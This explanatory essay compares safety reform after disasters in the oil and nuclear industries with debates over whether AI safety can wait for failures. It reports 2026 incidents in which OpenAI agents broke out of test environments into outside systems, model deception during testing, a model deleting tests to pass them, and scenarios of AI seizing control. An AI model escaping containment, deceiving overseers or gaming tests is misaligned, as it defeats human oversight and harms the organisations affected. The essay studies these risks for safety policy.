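# Safety reform before or after disaster: the record of other industries and whether AI can wait for failures

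## What reactive and proactive safety mean

Reactive safety means changing rules and practice in response to harm that has already happened. Proactive safety means looking for ways a system could fail, and acting on them, before harm occurs. The offshore oil industry has examples of both. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, proposed requiring operators to produce a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. British law soon required one for every offshore installation. The oil company Shell came to grade possible accidents on a chart by severity and likelihood. The least likely column held events "never heard of in industry", and any of these that could kill several people still ranked as a medium risk that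 called for controls.

Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University who worked with Shell on safety, describes this history in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*. By his account, Shell built its system while the legal requirements that followed Piper Alpha were spreading from country to country, so this foresight also followed a disaster. Before then, he writes, people in the industry could typically trace a safety requirement to a particular accident, and the requirements accumulated. Auditors counted fire extinguishers to check whether a site had as many as the law required, but the count indicated little about whether the site was safe.

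Under Shell's four-step method, staff listed the hazards of an operation, judged how important each one was, controlled the important ones, and planned what to do if a control failed. The hazards ranged from gas releases to hippopotamus attacks, and staff added to the list by brainstorming as well as by studying past accidents. Some people at Shell thought good controls made the last step unnecessary, but Hudson considered that belief dangerous because controls do fail. The method also has a weakness, which he mentions only in passing. Analysts may treat very rare hazards as non-existent and ignore them, and someone has to estimate how rare a hazard is before anyone has seen it.

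### Safety culture

A hazard list is useful only if people act on it. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when no rule or inspector forces it to act. The term came out of the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, which also led governments to sign new treaties. A panel of experts advising the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the term in its report on the accident. The panel used it again in a 1988 statement of basic safety principles, but left its meaning open.

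The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance" and take priority over everything else. This can read like a truism, and the panel expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did it. The panel therefore looked for visible signs of an attitude that cannot be observed directly, such as a written policy that puts safety above production targets and project schedules, or an internal unit that scrutinises safety practice and reports to senior management. But it insisted that staff who follow good procedures mechanically do not yet have a safety culture.

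Other industries and regulators have since written their own definitions of safety culture. The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter in an American study of offshore oil, defines it most plainly, as the actions people take and the decisions they make "when no one is watching".

Companies have often developed their safety cultures reactively. The French electricity company EDF set up an independent line of safety oversight after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, put specialists in human error into every nuclear plant after Chernobyl, and revised its approach again after the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, according to its representative in *Safety Cultures, Safety Models* (Gilbert, Journé and colleagues). Yet the National Academies, following the psychologist James Reason, reject the popular belief that it takes a catastrophe to create a safety culture. In their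 view, the changes organisations make after a catastrophe are often short-lived, and lasting changes come from the long and rather dull work of applying practical measures.

### The ladder from pathological to generative

The best-known scale for comparing organisations' progress on safety grew out of the work of Ron Westrum, an American sociologist who sorted organisations into three types by how they treat unwelcome information. In a pathological organisation, people hide it and punish whoever brings it. In a bureaucratic one, managers tolerate the messenger but may ignore the message. In a generative one, managers look for problems and train people to report them. *Safety Culture*, a 1999 workshop paper by Hudson, sets out a longer version that he developed in the oil and gas industry with Westrum's help. It adds two stages, reactive and proactive, and renames the bureaucratic stage "calculative"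 because managers at that stage justify safety by calculating risks, costs and benefits.

| Rung | Prevailing attitude | What the workplace looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Nobody cares, so long as the firm does not get caught | Dangerous and messy; managers neither know nor care |
| Reactive | Safety matters, and a great deal happens after each accident | Meets basic legal requirements; staff tidy up when an inspection is due |
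| Calculative | The firm has a system for managing every hazard | Clean and orderly; managers give prizes for good housekeeping |
| Proactive | People work on the problems they still find | Managers find time and money for improvements before any accident |
| Generative | Safety is simply how the firm does business | Workers arrange their own surroundings; managers pass on what works to other sites |

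A firm on the calculative rung has plenty of statistics, procedures and risk assessments, so outsiders can easily misjudge it. Hudson still classes its approach as reactive because it uses past experience to decide what to do in future. On higher rungs, people attend to problems that have not yet hurt anyone, and they don't take a quiet year as evidence that all is well. Safety researchers call this attitude chronic unease.

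Hudson believes that an organisation cannot skip from reactive to proactive, because proactive firms rely on the kind of systems that calculative firms build. He presents this as logic and offers no data. He says organisations slip back easily because managers see the accident figures improve, conclude that they have solved the problem, and cut the work that led to the improvement.

The injury statistics give this picture limited support. Across the oil and gas industry, the rate of injuries that made workers miss work fell after 1989, as management systems became established. Hudson says that one can infer the systems' effect from these figures but cannot prove it. At one company, a considerable part of the fall came from moving injured workers to restricted duties, so that their injuries no longer counted as lost time.

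### What critics say about the concept

Many organisations now use the ladder to measure themselves. One such tool is the Energy Institute's *HSE 205 Understanding your HSE culture (version 5)* (2021), where HSE stands for health, safety and environment. Its publisher calls it one of the most widely used in the world. The IAEA has released a tool that lets organisations set goals for their safety culture and track progress (World Nuclear News, *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*). It is much less clear whether organisations with good scores have fewer accidents.

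*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares a Dutch air force helicopter squadron's safety culture score with an accident, which a coincidence made possible. In September 2013, members of the squadron filled in a survey made up of 28 sets of five workplace descriptions. Each set had one description for each rung of the ladder, in random order, and respondents picked the one that best fitted their squadron. Thirty-one of the 76 staff replied. On the whole, they described a mature culture in which crews were free to act on their own judgement and even to break a rule for the sake of safety.

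The next month one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The crew had rejected the ground marshaller's parking spot as unsafe and continued without the marshaller's help. The co-pilot saw the post, judged it far enough away, and did not mention it to the others. Official investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. So the independence that had earned the squadron a high score in September was a cause of the accident in October. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, Antonsen had earlier found the same kind of reversal in *Assessing Safety Culture*, which compared a 2003 survey on the Norwegian platform Snorre Alpha with two investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004.

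The Dutch paper's title claims too much, because one squadron and one accident cannot show that high scores predict accidents. Investigators who know how a flight ended may well see recklessness in behaviour that the crew, a month before, saw as initiative. The case supports only the narrower point that a good score does not guarantee safety. Survey results also depend on who answers. The National Academies report that senior executives consistently rate their organisation's safety culture more highly than middle managers and front-line workers do.

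The same chapter also contains the best evidence on the other side, citing several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that link stronger safety cultures to closer compliance with safety rules and to fewer accidents and injuries. Research on offshore platforms has also linked stronger safety cultures to fewer oil and gas leaks. The concept of safety culture therefore probably does describe something real across many workplaces, even if a survey of one workplace is a poor guide to its next accident.

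Another complaint is that investigators blame a poor safety culture once the damage is done, as they did after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Fukushima accident and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Silbey (2009) found that references to safety culture more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and observed that a broken culture had become a familiar explanation for technological failure. She objects that this explanation hides differences of power and interest inside organisations and often makes the workers with the least authority responsible for safety.

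Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, would drop the term. In his chapter of the book by Gilbert and colleagues, he discusses BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Observers said the refinery had a culture of "casual compliance", meaning workers followed procedures when they found it convenient. Hopkins accepts this as a description but thinks it is harmful to treat it as a root cause, because doing so encourages people to blame the workforce and stop asking about incentives, supervision and the quality of the procedures.

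Hopkins prefers to define culture as a group's collective practices and look for what produces them. On the railways around Sydney, senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, and drivers who missed the schedule faced sanctions. Some trains ran too fast as a result, and an inquiry counted the pressure to run on time among the causes of a fatal crash in 1999. His definition is more useful for comparing industries because an outsider can check who receives which figures, and who gets punished for what, without waiting for a crash.

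### Near misses, precursors and two terms from AI

Avoided accidents leave little trace, so an organisation can find it hard to know how safe it is. Many therefore study smaller events. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Dutch helicopter flight would have been a near miss if the rotor had narrowly cleared the light post. A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that contains part of the sequence of a later accident, such as a valve that sticks harmlessly one year and contributes to an accident when it sticks again the next. People usually recognise a precursor only after the accident. Acting on either kind of event falls between reactive and proactive safety, because something has already gone wrong but the serious harm has not yet happened.

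A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time, so the models that qualify change as developers release stronger ones. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers did not intend. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests is misaligned in a small way if it deletes the tests. Misalignment differs from an ordinary malfunction, in which a system fails to do what its makers built it to do, and from misuse, in which a person directs the system towards harm.

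By the usual account, nuclear power, medicine and other dangerous industries tightened their safety practices mostly after people had died or nearly died. The question is whether the AI industry can do the same, since some AI failures might leave nobody able to learn from them. Some argue that developers and governments should correct their practices after each failure, others that they should act before the first serious one, and others that they should have reforms ready for the crisis that will make those reforms politically possible.

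## The case for learning from failures as they happen

### Wildavsky on trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for learning from failures long before today's AI. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) drew on how animals, plants and the human body cope with danger. The essay *Carrying the Fire* reproduces the book's opening claim that people manage risk in two basic ways, "trial and error, and trial without error". In trial and error, people try something new, see what goes wrong and correct it, while trial without error forbids them to try anything until someone has shown that it will do no harm.

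Wildavsky called the matching strategies resilience and anticipation. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (*Reason* magazine, 2007) quotes a definition of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they have appeared. A government that bans a drug is anticipating, and an inventive biomedical industry makes a society more resilient. Anticipation requires knowing which danger is coming, while resilience depends on general resources such as knowledge, money and spare capacity, which are useful even against dangers nobody predicted. Shell's hazard method was mostly anticipation, but its last step, planning for the failure of a control, was a form of resilience.

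Wildavsky objected to trial without error because it removes the trials that produce knowledge. Some of a new machine's faults will show up only in use, so a regulator who demands proof of safety before anyone runs it is forbidding the trials that the proof depends on. If the regulator holds firm, those faults stay unknown and people go on using whatever the machine would have replaced, with its own dangers. Wildavsky also thought that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it somewhere else, onto people who have no practice in handling it. And he counted wealth as a protection, because richer people can afford better food and see doctors more often, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of his ideas from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group.

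The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 was an early test of these views. Wildavsky had recently published an article titled "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and four days after the accident he wrote to *American Scientist* to ask whether it had refuted his article. In the letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that it had not, because the news that accidents happen only suggests that "risk is part of life rather than the reverse". The reply is consistent, but he could have given it after almost any accident that people survived, so it is hard to say what evidence would have changed his mind.

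Wildavsky accepted that his preference for resilience had a limit. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society so precarious that the slightest error might spread through the whole system and end in catastrophe would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". *Searching for Safety* likewise allows that governments should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His preference for resilience therefore applies to errors that are survivable and reversible. But a society has to work out which errors meet these conditions before it makes them, which itself requires anticipation.

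### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls its version of trial and error iterative deployment. It releases AI systems in steps, watches what people do with each one, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. The company came to describe its work this way over time. In 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. By June 2023, chief executive Sam Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* included a section titled "Deployment Safety and Learning."

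OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. The argument depends on how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, will arrive. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. In that case, developers could learn little about the world-changing system from today's systems, and the best they could do would be to practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along it. Each system would then resemble the next closely enough for developers to learn from it, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI observed that whether people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback or a learning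 opportunity depended on which of these two futures they expected.

The doctrine relies on foresight as well as on learning from failures. OpenAI tests models before release, and wrote in the same statement that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. It listed an irrecoverable loss of human thriving among the possible results of failure. In effect, it proposed to run smaller trials as the possible errors became more serious. It expected that some future models might be too risky to release in the ordinary way, in which case it might test them in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release only the tools and discoveries they produced.

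Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the statement. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the statement tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint points to a gap in the doctrine. Even if trials yield knowledge that nothing else can, the general argument for them doesn't establish how much evidence of safety a developer should demand before starting one.

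### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, reach a similar preference for a different reason. They rely on society adopting the technology slowly, whereas OpenAI relies on the technology itself progressing gradually. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while remaining under human control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

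They separate inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they find that something limits the speed of each stage. American factories needed nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get much productivity out of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old. They argue that people and organisations change their habits slowly even when software reaches them immediately, and that the delay gives them time to find and fix what goes wrong.

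Adoption should be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One example is a tool from the health software company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. The case supports Wildavsky's argument, since the fault escaped testing and was found only in use. It also shows the harm of learning this way, which fell on patients.

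Proponents of learning from failures as they happen take self-driving cars as their model. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software, but safety concerns limited how far developers could expand testing in each round, so the cycle took more than two decades. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how one company, Waymo, began with safety drivers in fenced-off areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads are regular and the weather is good. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. This is probably the best recent example of staged trials making a dangerous technology safer. But Skorburg observes that developers have released today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in nearly the opposite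 way, with abilities far ahead of their reliability.

For catastrophes, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which they define, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because its dangers are hard to establish before people use it. They also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there is no record of similar events to base them on. Resilience still requires a good deal of work before any harm occurs. Their proposed policies include early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences for the systems that attackers are likely to target. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models,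 whose developers publish the files needed to run them. They argue that a society that relies on such restrictions has little else to protect it when the restrictions fail.

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising any workflows. Kapoor and Narayanan say so in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They argue that protection against misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to help defenders. Their precedent is the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds knocked major websites offline. Engineers responded with faster patching, safer browsers and payments to people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for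 a time, and that American governments have so far put little into resilience. This lack of investment is a problem for their argument, because society can't absorb harm unless someone has paid for the means to do so.

### The argument in steps

Wildavsky, OpenAI and the two Princeton researchers differ about who should run the trials and how much governments should restrict them. The core of their reasoning is the same:

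1. Nobody can predict all the ways in which a new technology will fail.
2. Use brings out failures that earlier testing misses, so a society that forbids use until someone proves safety also gives up that knowledge.
3. Premise: failures come in graded sizes, and small ones arrive before large ones.
4. Premise: people notice the small failures and trace them to their causes.
5. Premise: people can reverse the harm, or at least stop it and withdraw or repair the system.
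6. Premise: the lessons carry over to stronger systems.
7. A society that introduces the technology in stages, corrects each failure and keeps resources in reserve for surprises will therefore end up safer than one that tries to prevent every failure in advance.

The sepsis tool and other cases provide good evidence for steps 1 and 2. The conclusion also depends on the four premises, each of which could hold for some kinds of AI failure but not others.

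Narayanan and Kapoor defend the premise that failures come in graded sizes by describing how organisations hand over responsibility. They argue that a system has to perform well in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole, it would be taken out of use long before it ran a factory. Failures so far are at least compatible with this. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sets out five warning levels for loss of control over AI. Level 0 means normal operation, Level 1 means warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. The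 scale helps sort events that have happened, but it gives no assurance that the next failure will be only one level worse. Some critics doubt that anyone would be able to run another trial after the worst errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a failure is much easier to notice when a car crashes than when a social media feed may have harmed its users. Researchers still dispute what the feeds did, companies have neglected safety and regulators have been slow. Advanced AI adds another difficulty because a model might behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem, partly because developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch deception. Whether detection will keep pace with deception is an open question, and the record of known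 incidents cannot settle it because it omits whatever nobody detected.

Whether people can reverse a failure depends partly on how the developer released the system. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. This creates a tension in *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts open releases among the measures that make society more resilient, arguing that they spread power and give defenders good tools. The paper concedes that such releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government that changed course could stop only future releases.

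The evidence on whether lessons from one AI model carry over to the next comes mainly from OpenAI, and it is mixed. In its 2025 statement, the company called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems". *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which they were not enough. OpenAI staff had begun limited use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it failed in ways that the existing tests, designed around shorter tasks, had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. By OpenAI's account, the lessons from these first failures helped, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Because the trial took place inside the company, under monitoring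 and with few users, it is good evidence for small, closely watched trials but little evidence on whether a developer needs to release a model to the public in order to learn about it.

### How its defenders responded to the incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman continued to defend learning from failures as they happen. In September he said that AI accidents were unavoidable and suggested public reporting like aviation's, according to Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026). In November he described the break-ins as lessons and said that contact with the real world was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *New York Times*.

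Altman also said in October that the world would have to accept some "bad things" from AI but should not accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). This distinction is close to Wildavsky's condition and has the same difficulty, because developers have to tell in advance which risks are catastrophic.

OpenAI's position on regulation has moved further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements. He promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard, and it paused some of its training that autumn. He also endorsed Californian bills that OpenAI had previously declined to support, citing the recent jump in capabilities. No first step would be perfect, he wrote, but "the greater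 risk now is waiting too long to take one". OpenAI can consistently want laws early while it continues to learn about its models by using them. Still, it would have less reason to hurry if it expected every serious failure to be small enough to manage.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that the incidents support their belief in gradual change. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. The second concession removes part of the protection they had expected from slow adoption,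 which gives society time only after a product is released, because these agents did their damage during testing.

They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In their judgement, existing control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had not put adequate ones in place. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves. If they are right about the break-in, security engineers already knew how to prevent it, and OpenAI needed a reason to apply that knowledge rather than a new failure to learn from.

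## The case that some AI failures would leave no second chance

Wildavsky preferred trial and error except where a society could not recover from the error. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, wrote about such errors in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would suffer. He called a risk endurable if the people it strikes could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them for good. A stolen car is an endurable risk to one person, and genocide is a terminal risk to one people. An existential risk is terminal for all of humanity, meaning that it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

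Bostrom classed even a world war fought with conventional weapons as an endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover from it. People learned to manage many endurable dangers, such as poisonous food, car crashes and epidemics, by suffering them repeatedly. An existential disaster leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors", so Bostrom called reacting to failures after they happen unworkable for such risks. People would have to foresee new dangers, act decisively against them and bear the costs before anything had gone wrong. He doubted that they would do so readily, because they may not fear a disaster enough when nobody has lived through one like it, and because markets supply too little prevention when everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it.

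Bostrom's earliest human-made example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk because the people in charge had to act on what they knew then. Setting off the bomb to find out meant taking the risk.

Bostrom's point about learning is close to a truism, since people can't learn from an error that kills them all. Showing that a particular technology could cause such an error is much harder. His candidates in 2002 included a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. He ranked this danger below nuclear war and above an engineered virus, but offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

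### Extinction, loss of control and pandemics

People can correct a mistake only if some of them survive to work out what went wrong and still have the power to fix it. Extinction would leave no one to do this. A lasting loss of control to AI systems would leave people alive, and perhaps aware of their mistake, but unable to correct it. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers this outcome too, since humanity could survive with its potential permanently curtailed.

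An engineered pandemic would usually leave survivors who could learn from it. If someone used an AI model to design a virus that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could not undo the harm, but they could find out how the attacker had made the virus and tighten their control over laboratories and models. The pandemic would be existential only if it killed everyone or ruined civilisation for good. Bostrom mentions Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. Biologists learned something from that accident, but a similar one with a human virus could kill millions of people.

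The objection to waiting for failures is therefore stronger for extinction or a permanent loss of control than for a pandemic, because nobody could use the lesson afterward. People could still learn from a pandemic, so the objection there is to the deaths that would come before reform, as it was with Piper Alpha on a far smaller scale.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned Bostrom's general point into an argument about how developers build AI. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. It mainly concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success, in that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

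Yudkowsky's argument starts from how developers ordinarily improve a model. They run it, mark the bad results and train it to do better. They can repeat this only if they survive the bad results and stay in control, so they have to do it with systems too weak to cause lasting harm. But he thinks they can't stop at weak systems, because other developers would build stronger ones. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

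Sooner or later, then, someone will run a system that could kill everybody if its aims were wrong. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try. The developers' methods have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any they have tested. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and he expects that people would discover which ideas worked if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

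This would matter little if strong systems behaved like weak ones, but Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that they won't. A weak system has no real opportunity to overpower its operators, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. Some problems may appear only as systems grow more capable, such as an AI deliberately appearing well behaved to deceive the people training it. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the others will appear later, when developers can no longer trust what they see. Several problems may also arrive together. By analogy, natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, and for most of their history they roughly did, but contraception came in a burst of invention too fast for natural selection to correct.

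Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced each one in the right form and found solutions that still worked on stronger systems.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the argument to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After, when it could if it tried. An online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, illustrates the difference with a proposal to make a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. A trial period as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, while a real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament.

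Researchers could persuade a weak AI that it had a chance to seize power, and train it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could really seize power, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one. Researchers might account for these differences with a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, but the theory would be untested.

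Yudkowsky and Soares take their main scientific analogy from physics. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a great many fields, with only slight signs that it was incomplete, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for such a delivery and will destroy Earth if it goes wrong. A regulator would have had to refuse permission because of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, despite the theory's many successful predictions.

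The analogy shows that a well-tested theory can break down in new conditions, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a real regulator in that position probably could not have known to say no, which is part of why they want everyone to back away from superintelligence altogether. They acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as the designers of some space probes did, but those designers understood their machines far better than anyone understands AI.

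*AGI Ruin* also describes how a field normally becomes cautious. Young enthusiasts ignore their elders' warnings, discover that the problem is harder than they thought, and become the next generation of cynical veterans. The organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, for example, thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in AI in one summer. If a field's first major failure kills everyone, it never acquires any veterans. Yudkowsky therefore advises AI developers to adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance, which amounts to asking for a safety culture that did not grow out of accidents.

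### What a clean record can show

Some argue that humanity's survival of every danger so far is weak evidence against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because people can only look back on a past that they survived, so no historical record contains an unrecoverable failure. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered cosmic accidents that would sterilise the Earth. Even if such accidents struck a typical planet once every 10,000 years on average, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had been lucky. The survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years therefore does not by itself show that these accidents are rare.

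Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that our luck in surviving so far could not distort. If sterilising catastrophes were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this that such catastrophes strike a given planet no more than about once in a billion years, with 99.9% confidence. They warned that this limit does not generally cover human-made disasters, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes, which become possible only once people have the technology.

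Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* that when people estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or volcanic super-eruptions from how often these have happened, they systematically underestimate the risk of those that would leave no observers.

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this is a mistake. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a long series of human generations. Before each one there is an unknown chance *P* of a super-eruption, and life survives any given eruption with a known probability *q*. A person in generation *n* finds that eruptions preceded a fraction *f* of the generations and that none was fatal. Thomas argues that this person should estimate *P* just as one estimates the bias of a coin. If a coin's chance of landing heads is *p*, the probability that a fraction *f* of *n* tosses will be heads is

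*n*! / [(*fn*)! (*n* − *fn*)!] × *p*^(*fn*) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *fn*)

This is highest when *p* equals *f*, and the peak narrows as the number of tosses grows. Suppose a dog watches the tosses and, each time it sees heads, stays quiet with probability *q* and otherwise barks. Once the number of heads is known to be *fn*, the chance that the dog never barks is *q*^(*fn*), whatever the coin's bias, so its silence is not further evidence about that bias. A fatal eruption corresponds to a bark, so the absence of fatal eruptions is no reason to distrust the observed frequency.

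Thomas grants that, among worlds where life has survived, the record tends to show fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and he calculates that the two effects cancel out. His argument depends on whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. A Martian who had watched the Earth from safety could clearly do so, and Thomas holds that people on Earth should reach the same estimate.

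Thomas's argument is persuasive for dangers that stay much the same over a long period, but AI's record covers only a few years and each new model changes the danger. Years without a catastrophe are good evidence about the models people used in those years, but much weaker evidence about a model that can do things none of them could.

The observation effect also limits what we can learn from other industries. Every accident in their histories left somebody to hold an inquiry, as Lord Cullen did after Piper Alpha, so those histories can only show how well people respond to failures they survive. Thomas's argument does not fill this gap, because it concerns how often catastrophes happen.

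### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky within the month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the need to succeed on that try with being unable to learn beforehand. He says researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and set standards, which they cannot yet meet, for understanding an AI system's internal workings.

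Christiano also doubts that the critical try would come as such a leap. Training rewards models for doing impressive things, so a model that concealed its abilities would lose out to one that used them. Before any AI could invent weapons that overwhelm humanity, people would have slightly less capable ones that they could use to speed up alignment research. Developers can also keep training a model as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't have to apply a method developed on very weak systems directly to very strong ones. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance, and that solving it would let them observe the problems it would have hidden. Those later problems make no difference if deception remains unsolved.

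Christiano concedes a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expects no strong consensus about the danger until it is already serious. He also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He says this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one less.

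Christiano's reply therefore gives little support to waiting for failures. The experiments he describes are proactive, since researchers would deliberately create small failures to study them. He shows that foresight about AI need not be pure speculation, which weakens the case for Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment research, but he does not answer Bostrom's objection to the reactive approach.

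### Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

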